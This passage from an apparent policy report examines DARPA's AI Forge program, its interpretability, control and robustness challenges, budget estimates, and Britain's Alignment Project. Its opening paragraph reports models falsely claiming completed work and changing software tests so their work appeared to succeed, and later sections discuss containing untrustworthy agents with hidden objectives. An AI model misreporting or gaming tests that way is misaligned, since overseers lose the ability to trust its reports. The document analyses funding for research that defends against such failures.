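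Evidence from ordinary use is harder to dismiss. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use, the model sometimes claimed to have done things that its written reasoning showed it had not done. Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally changed software tests so that its work appeared to succeed, even when instructed not to. A commander whose resupply agent reported deliveries that never happened would want to know why, regardless of whether they thought AI could cause human extinction.

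The reliability argument supports research on failures that operators can already see, but it may not persuade anyone to fund methods that would work on systems much more capable than today's. Harris and colleagues asked for research on such methods, which the other six requests do not mention. The need for agreement could therefore explain why official documents call for interpretability and control in general but say little about deception or loss of control.

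It could also explain some of the vagueness. All three writers could sign a sentence about advancing "interpretability, control, and robustness", because each could read it as support for a different project. Naming a concrete task, such as detecting an agent that hides its objectives, would show which danger they had in mind and might restart the argument. Proposals to get security clearances for 50 experts or build a secure data center would not raise that disagreement, so the writers can describe them in detail and still agree.

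But agreeing on a budget should be no harder for research than for staff. The writers could have asked for $40 million for interpretability by 2028 without agreeing on what future agents would be like. Harris and colleagues shared a view of the danger and stated it openly, yet they also named no agency, sum or deadline in their summary.

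## From recommendation to funded program: AI Forge and the British Alignment Project

An agency can supply the details missing from a vague request. The Action Plan's call for a DARPA-led program on interpretability, control and robustness scored only 2 on the specificity scale. Less than a year later, DARPA had turned it into AI Forge, a program with 15 research questions, a price range for projects and a process for choosing them.

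### From one sentence to 15 research questions

In January 2026, DARPA brought together eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and other officials to agree on the most important problems. DARPA also talked to the people who wrote the Action Plan, who could explain what they had meant. Hegseth issued his strategy, with its line about "imperfect alignment", in the same month, so some of his department's AI officers were helping to plan research on misaligned agents while he was telling them to move faster.

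DARPA published the resulting guide on June 1, with five challenges in each of the three areas. By October it had revised the list for a second round of projects. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the website of the program's research forum, lists the titles. The table traces one topic in each area.

| Action Plan, July 2025 | A research question from June 2026 | A related challenge from October 2026 |
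|---|---|---|
| "AI interpretability" | Which internal mechanisms cause a model's decision, and how will they behave under stress? | Predict emerging failure |
| "AI control systems" | How can a model recognize that its goals or circumstances have changed, and defer to people? | Verify steerability as objectives and conditions change |
| "Adversarial robustness" | How can a system withstand corrupted training data that nobody can find? | Preserve mission integrity against adaptive adversaries |

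The June questions would earn the point for a concrete task, unlike the Action Plan's sentence. But they set no numerical targets, such as the share of failures a tool has to predict, so reviewers will have to judge for themselves whether a project has succeeded.

DARPA's questions weaken the argument that the field is too immature for specific requests. But DARPA needed a workshop with more than 20 organizations to write them, and the White House had one line in a plan with nearly a hundred actions. The White House understandably left the questions to DARPA, but it could have named a budget without a workshop.

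### Two of the interpretability challenges

The first challenge is to scale up causal interpretability, in which researchers suppress a signal inside a model, such as the army's resupply agent, and see whether the model's decisions change. Academics have run such experiments, but mostly as demonstrations.

DARPA wants methods that operators can rely on during a mission, which requires more than one successful experiment. Researchers would have to show how the mechanism behaves under stress and whether the agent's internal logic shifts during use. An officer could then predict before a battle that the agent will abandon a unit if the enemy cuts the northern road, and test that prediction in a simulation. This can be difficult with a large model because several mechanisms may produce the same behavior. If researchers suppress one and the agent's routes stay the same, another may have taken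 over.

The second challenge is to explain failures without looking inside the model. An agency that uses a company's model over a network may have no access to its internals, and some of the worst failures appear only after a long series of interactions. Suppose a unit runs out of fuel on day 20 of a campaign. The cause could be a forged road report on day 3, a database update on day 9, or a slow drift in the agent's behavior that no single event explains.

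One approach is to replay the campaign from day 3 without the forged report. Because the agent may act differently each time, researchers would need to run the replay many times both with and without the report. If the unit ran out of fuel in 70 of 100 runs with the report and 10 of 100 without it, the report would be a likely cause. But 20 days of messages contain thousands of possible causes, and some may matter only in combination. The replay also has to simulate how different orders would have affected the roads, drivers and enemy. DARPA therefore wants tools that monitor an agent continuously and keep records that investigators can verify and replay.

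Both challenges would count as interpretability research under the definition used here. The remaining three are about producing explanations automatically, tracing the plans and memories of AI agents, and evaluating AI systems that make scientific discoveries. Automating explanations is risky because the system can write fluent explanations that do not match what the model did, and officers might trust the model more because of them.

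### Control of present and future systems

The control challenges cover a system's whole working life. Researchers would try to build models that detect their own uncertainty and request help, and to keep a record of every component in a system, including code written by other AI agents. They would also work on containing agents, correcting them while they run, and designing tests that predict behavior in the field.

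DARPA tells researchers working on containment to assume that the agent may not be trustworthy, because its learned goals may differ from what its operators intend. This is AI control in the narrower sense, and it goes well beyond the problem raised in the Action Plan, that engineers cannot explain a model's outputs. DARPA also wants the research to prepare for keeping people in control of "future, more capable AI systems". When technical staff wrote the details, they thus brought back a concern that most general strategy documents leave out.

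Containment also has to be fast enough to use. If an officer had to approve every order the resupply agent gave, the trucks would wait. As one option, DARPA suggests requiring approval only for high-stakes actions and checking the rest afterward or by sampling. For example, the army could require a signature for diverting ammunition and audit a sample of routine fuel deliveries.

### What DARPA narrowed to national security

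The White House wanted AI that the government could use in defense and other settings where lives are at stake. DARPA narrowed this to defense and concentrated on needs it considers unique to national security. Agents may have to act faster than people can supervise them, handle information at different levels of classification, and work with old military systems. Explanations have to suit particular jobs, and researchers must measure them on mission-related benchmarks.

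Much of the work would still be useful elsewhere. A hospital also needs to know why an agent failed after a long series of decisions, and two of the challenges mention automated science. The narrower focus probably affects which tests and projects are chosen more than it affects the underlying methods.

In one case, DARPA settles a policy question in advance. It holds that the benefits of letting deployed systems keep learning from new data outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to make such learning secure. A team that thinks the army should freeze its models before deployment would have to apply under another challenge or look for funding elsewhere.

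GovSignals, the company that runs the forum's online platform, names 13 government sponsors on its page *About AI Forge*. Eleven are military or intelligence organizations, and the other two, NSF and CAISI, are civilian. The forum's Governing Council chooses the projects, and a shared interest in military use could lead it to prefer a tool for today's battle-planning agents over research on deception in future agents.

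DARPA offers the companies credibility in national security, influence over how the government verifies AI systems, and help from university researchers on problems that no company expects to turn into a product soon. It hopes the research will persuade companies to invest in the same problems, in which case a small program could affect much larger private budgets. Otherwise, the government will have paid for methods that the developers of the most advanced models ignore.

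Some people interested in alignment welcomed the program anyway. The forum post *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report* calls the program's work a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military use. This is a different benefit from discovering new methods, because even a good interpretability tool can't help with the resupply agent if the army's engineers don't know about it.

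### How universities compete

On June 1, DARPA asked universities to describe what they could contribute and received nearly 130 responses. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the competition. It sends the universities' abstracts to the Governing Council, which invites some teams to present at a pitch day and then picks the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university, and the team has 12 months to complete the project and demonstrate the results.

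Each university may submit only one abstract per round, on one challenge. A university with strong groups in both interpretability and robustness therefore has to choose between them before the Governing Council sees an abstract from either. The limit keeps the number of applications manageable, but it makes the mix of proposals depend partly on university politics. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can take part if the government approves them before the pitch phase.

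The terms address two of the obstacles university researchers face. On top of their budgets, projects get cloud computing and model credits with no fixed limit, although each team has to justify its request. Teams are also expected to release their results under permissive open-source licenses, which addresses CNAS's concern that companies may keep useful research secret. But the published terms do not guarantee access to the internals of a leading company's model. Without that access, a team working on the first interpretability challenge would have to use an open-weight model.

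For the second round, the program reduced the 15 challenges to nine and added a fourth area, assurance:

| Area | Challenges in June | Challenges in October |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 |
| Control | 5 | 3 |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 |
| Assurance | – | 2 |

Interpretability and robustness each lost three challenges, but interpretability changed less than the count suggests. One of its challenges, verifying scientific results, moved to assurance. The two that remain, on predicting failures and establishing their causes, are broad enough to include most of the earlier questions. Control gained a challenge on AI systems that carry out research and development autonomously. CNAS considers models that help build their successors one of the most dangerous cases, so the addition brings the program closer to the concerns of alignment researchers.

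Under the coding rule, seven of the 15 challenges from June clearly qualify as interpretability or control research. Of the other eight, five are on robustness, two on evaluation and one on tracing a system's components. Judging by their titles, five of the nine challenges from October qualify, which raises the share from just under half to just over half.

The program's page still showed no active projects or published outcomes in August, and no award seems to have become public by early December. The first round of applications has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, so the Governing Council may have chosen projects without announcing them, or Riverside Research may still be negotiating the subcontracts. A project that started in December would finish at the end of 2027, almost two and a half years after the Action Plan.

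### How much AI Forge might spend

DARPA's request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), gives a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, with "several" awards expected each year. The first round capped each project's budget at $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead but not computing. This is an ordinary size for DARPA research on language models. For example, a team from the University of Maryland and New York University received $1.8 million for benchmarks that help make such models more reliable, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*.

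DARPA has not published a total for AI Forge. The Pentagon's list of research accounts, the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), requests $5.04 billion for DARPA in fiscal year 2027, divided among nine accounts, none named after the program. One account, "Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics", contains $1.6 billion, and AI Forge could easily fit into an account that size without appearing in the list. This makes the program easy to start and easy to cut, because DARPA could move the money to another subject without changing a line that Congress would notice.

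The yearly cost therefore has to be estimated from the size and number of projects. The number of awards in each case below is an assumption.

| Case | Awards a year | Average award | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | $750,000 | $3 million |
| Middle | 8 | $1.5 million | $12 million |
| High | 12 | $3 million | $36 million |

These totals leave out computing, administration and DARPA's own staff. In the middle case, AI Forge would take about 0.24 percent of DARPA's requested budget. If the Governing Council spread the awards evenly across the June challenges, interpretability and control research would receive about $5.6 million a year. The middle case is less than a third of the $40 million a year that Kraprayoon proposed for a fellowship and small grants.

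Eight awards would reach about 6 percent of the universities that responded. Many of the others may have had little to offer, since describing a university's abilities is much easier than writing a good proposal. Still, a shortage of interested universities is unlikely to limit the program.

Other military spending on AI is much larger:

| Item | Amount | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forge, one year (estimate) | $3 million to $36 million | University research |
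| Each of four contracts with AI companies, 2025 | up to $200 million | Models and prototypes for the Pentagon |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure, 2027 request | $4.2 billion | Computing equipment owned by the government |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, 2027 request | $54.6 billion | Development and prototypes for autonomous warfare |

The infrastructure request is 350 times the middle estimate for AI Forge. That ratio is weak evidence of how much the Pentagon values understanding its models, because data centers and chips cost far more than professors and students. The $200 million figures are ceilings that the Pentagon may never reach, and the money is for products it wants to use. A fairer test is whether a small part of the larger sums would make a difference to research. One percent of the infrastructure request would be $42 million, more than AI Forge would spend even in the high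 case.

The two largest requests are also uncertain. All of the infrastructure money and more than 98 percent of the autonomous warfare money depend on a reconciliation bill, a budget law passed separately from Congress's yearly spending bills. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $350 billion in department-wide requests that depend on reconciliation. If Congress rejects the bill, the infrastructure line, which had no funding in the two previous years according to the military news site Defence Blog, could receive nothing. The autonomous warfare group would still have a $1 billion request in the ordinary budget.

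DARPA's request is entirely in the ordinary budget, but that budget was not settled either. According to *FY2027 Defense Budget* (Gettinger, 2026), Congress had passed neither the defense authorization act nor the defense spending bill for 2027 by September 3. The Senate committee was still preparing its spending bill in mid-November.

### Earlier US programs

The US government had funded related research before the Action Plan through DARPA's Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021. The program paid university and company teams to build systems that could explain their decisions to users, and a separate team to study the psychology of explanation. Its organizers found that people preferred systems that gave explanations, and that explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. But explanations that took too much effort to understand could slow people down. The program dealt mainly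 with systems that classified images or made single decisions, whereas AI Forge has to explain agents that act over days or weeks.

DARPA's Explainable AI program had four years to produce results, while an AI Forge project has 12 months. Short projects let DARPA respond to new models and drop weak ideas. They suit a team that already has a promising method, but a doctoral student who joins one could spend most of a degree looking for the next grant.

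DARPA's $2 billion AI Next campaign also included work on explanation. But DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* lists "explanation and assurance" as only one of several kinds of technique in its AI programs, so the $2 billion is not a measure of interpretability funding.

In 2023, NSF started a civilian program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) helped fund. It offered up to $20 million for research on systems that engineers could show, with high confidence, to be safe. NSF announced $10.9 million in grants that October. The program was closer to alignment than Explainable AI was, though it also covered robots and other physical systems.

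Both agencies had programs in this area before the Action Plan, so some of this research would probably have happened without the Plan's recommendation. The Plan probably made AI Forge easier to start and brought DARPA, NSF and CAISI together.

### Britain's Alignment Project

On July 30, 2025, a week after the White House published the Action Plan, the British government announced the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The fund began with £15 million from a coalition that included British and Canadian public bodies, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and philanthropic donors. It offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and Amazon Web Services contributed computing credits.

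By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined, and the fund had grown to £27 million (roughly $36 million), including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI awarded the first 60 grants that month, to projects in eight countries, and planned another round for the summer. Even if those grants had used the whole fund, they would have averaged £450,000, less than half of AI Forge's first-round cap. AISI is therefore spreading its money over many smaller projects, including theoretical ones that need little computing.

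The British fund is also much more directly about alignment than AI Forge is. Its research areas include interpretability and the monitoring of AI systems, as well as game theory, cognitive science and the theory of computation, which might help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers do not have to connect their work to a military mission. For example, a proposal on how to check an argument too complicated for any person to follow would fit the British fund, but it would be a natural choice for AI Forge only if it had a national-security use.

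The Strategic Defence Review, published in June 2025, calls for the British armed forces to make much greater use of AI and autonomous systems, but none of its 62 recommendations is to fund alignment research. Someone who looked only at defense documents would therefore miss the Alignment Project.

The clearest precedents are in civilian policy. The National AI Strategy of 2021 said the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, but it did not set up a research fund. In January 2025, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government, recommended expanding AISI's research, including work on "foundational safety". That recommendation would score 1, for naming the agency. As in the United States, a vague recommendation came before a much more specific program.

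AISI is a security body, but it belongs to the science and technology department rather than the Ministry of Defence. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when ministers renamed it and emphasized cyberattacks, weapons and crime. The Alignment Project followed less than six months later, so the new emphasis on security did not prevent AISI from funding alignment research. By then AISI had its own alignment researchers, who could define the problems and judge proposals. The American center was similarly renamed but has mainly tested models, and its part in AI Forge is to advise a program that DARPA leads.

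AISI tests models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies help pay for its research fund. They have good reasons to support work they can use, and their money lets AISI award more grants. But if the fund came to depend on them, AISI might hesitate to support research that made their models look unsafe. It could reduce that risk by publishing how it chooses projects and making sure that public money alone could keep the fund running.
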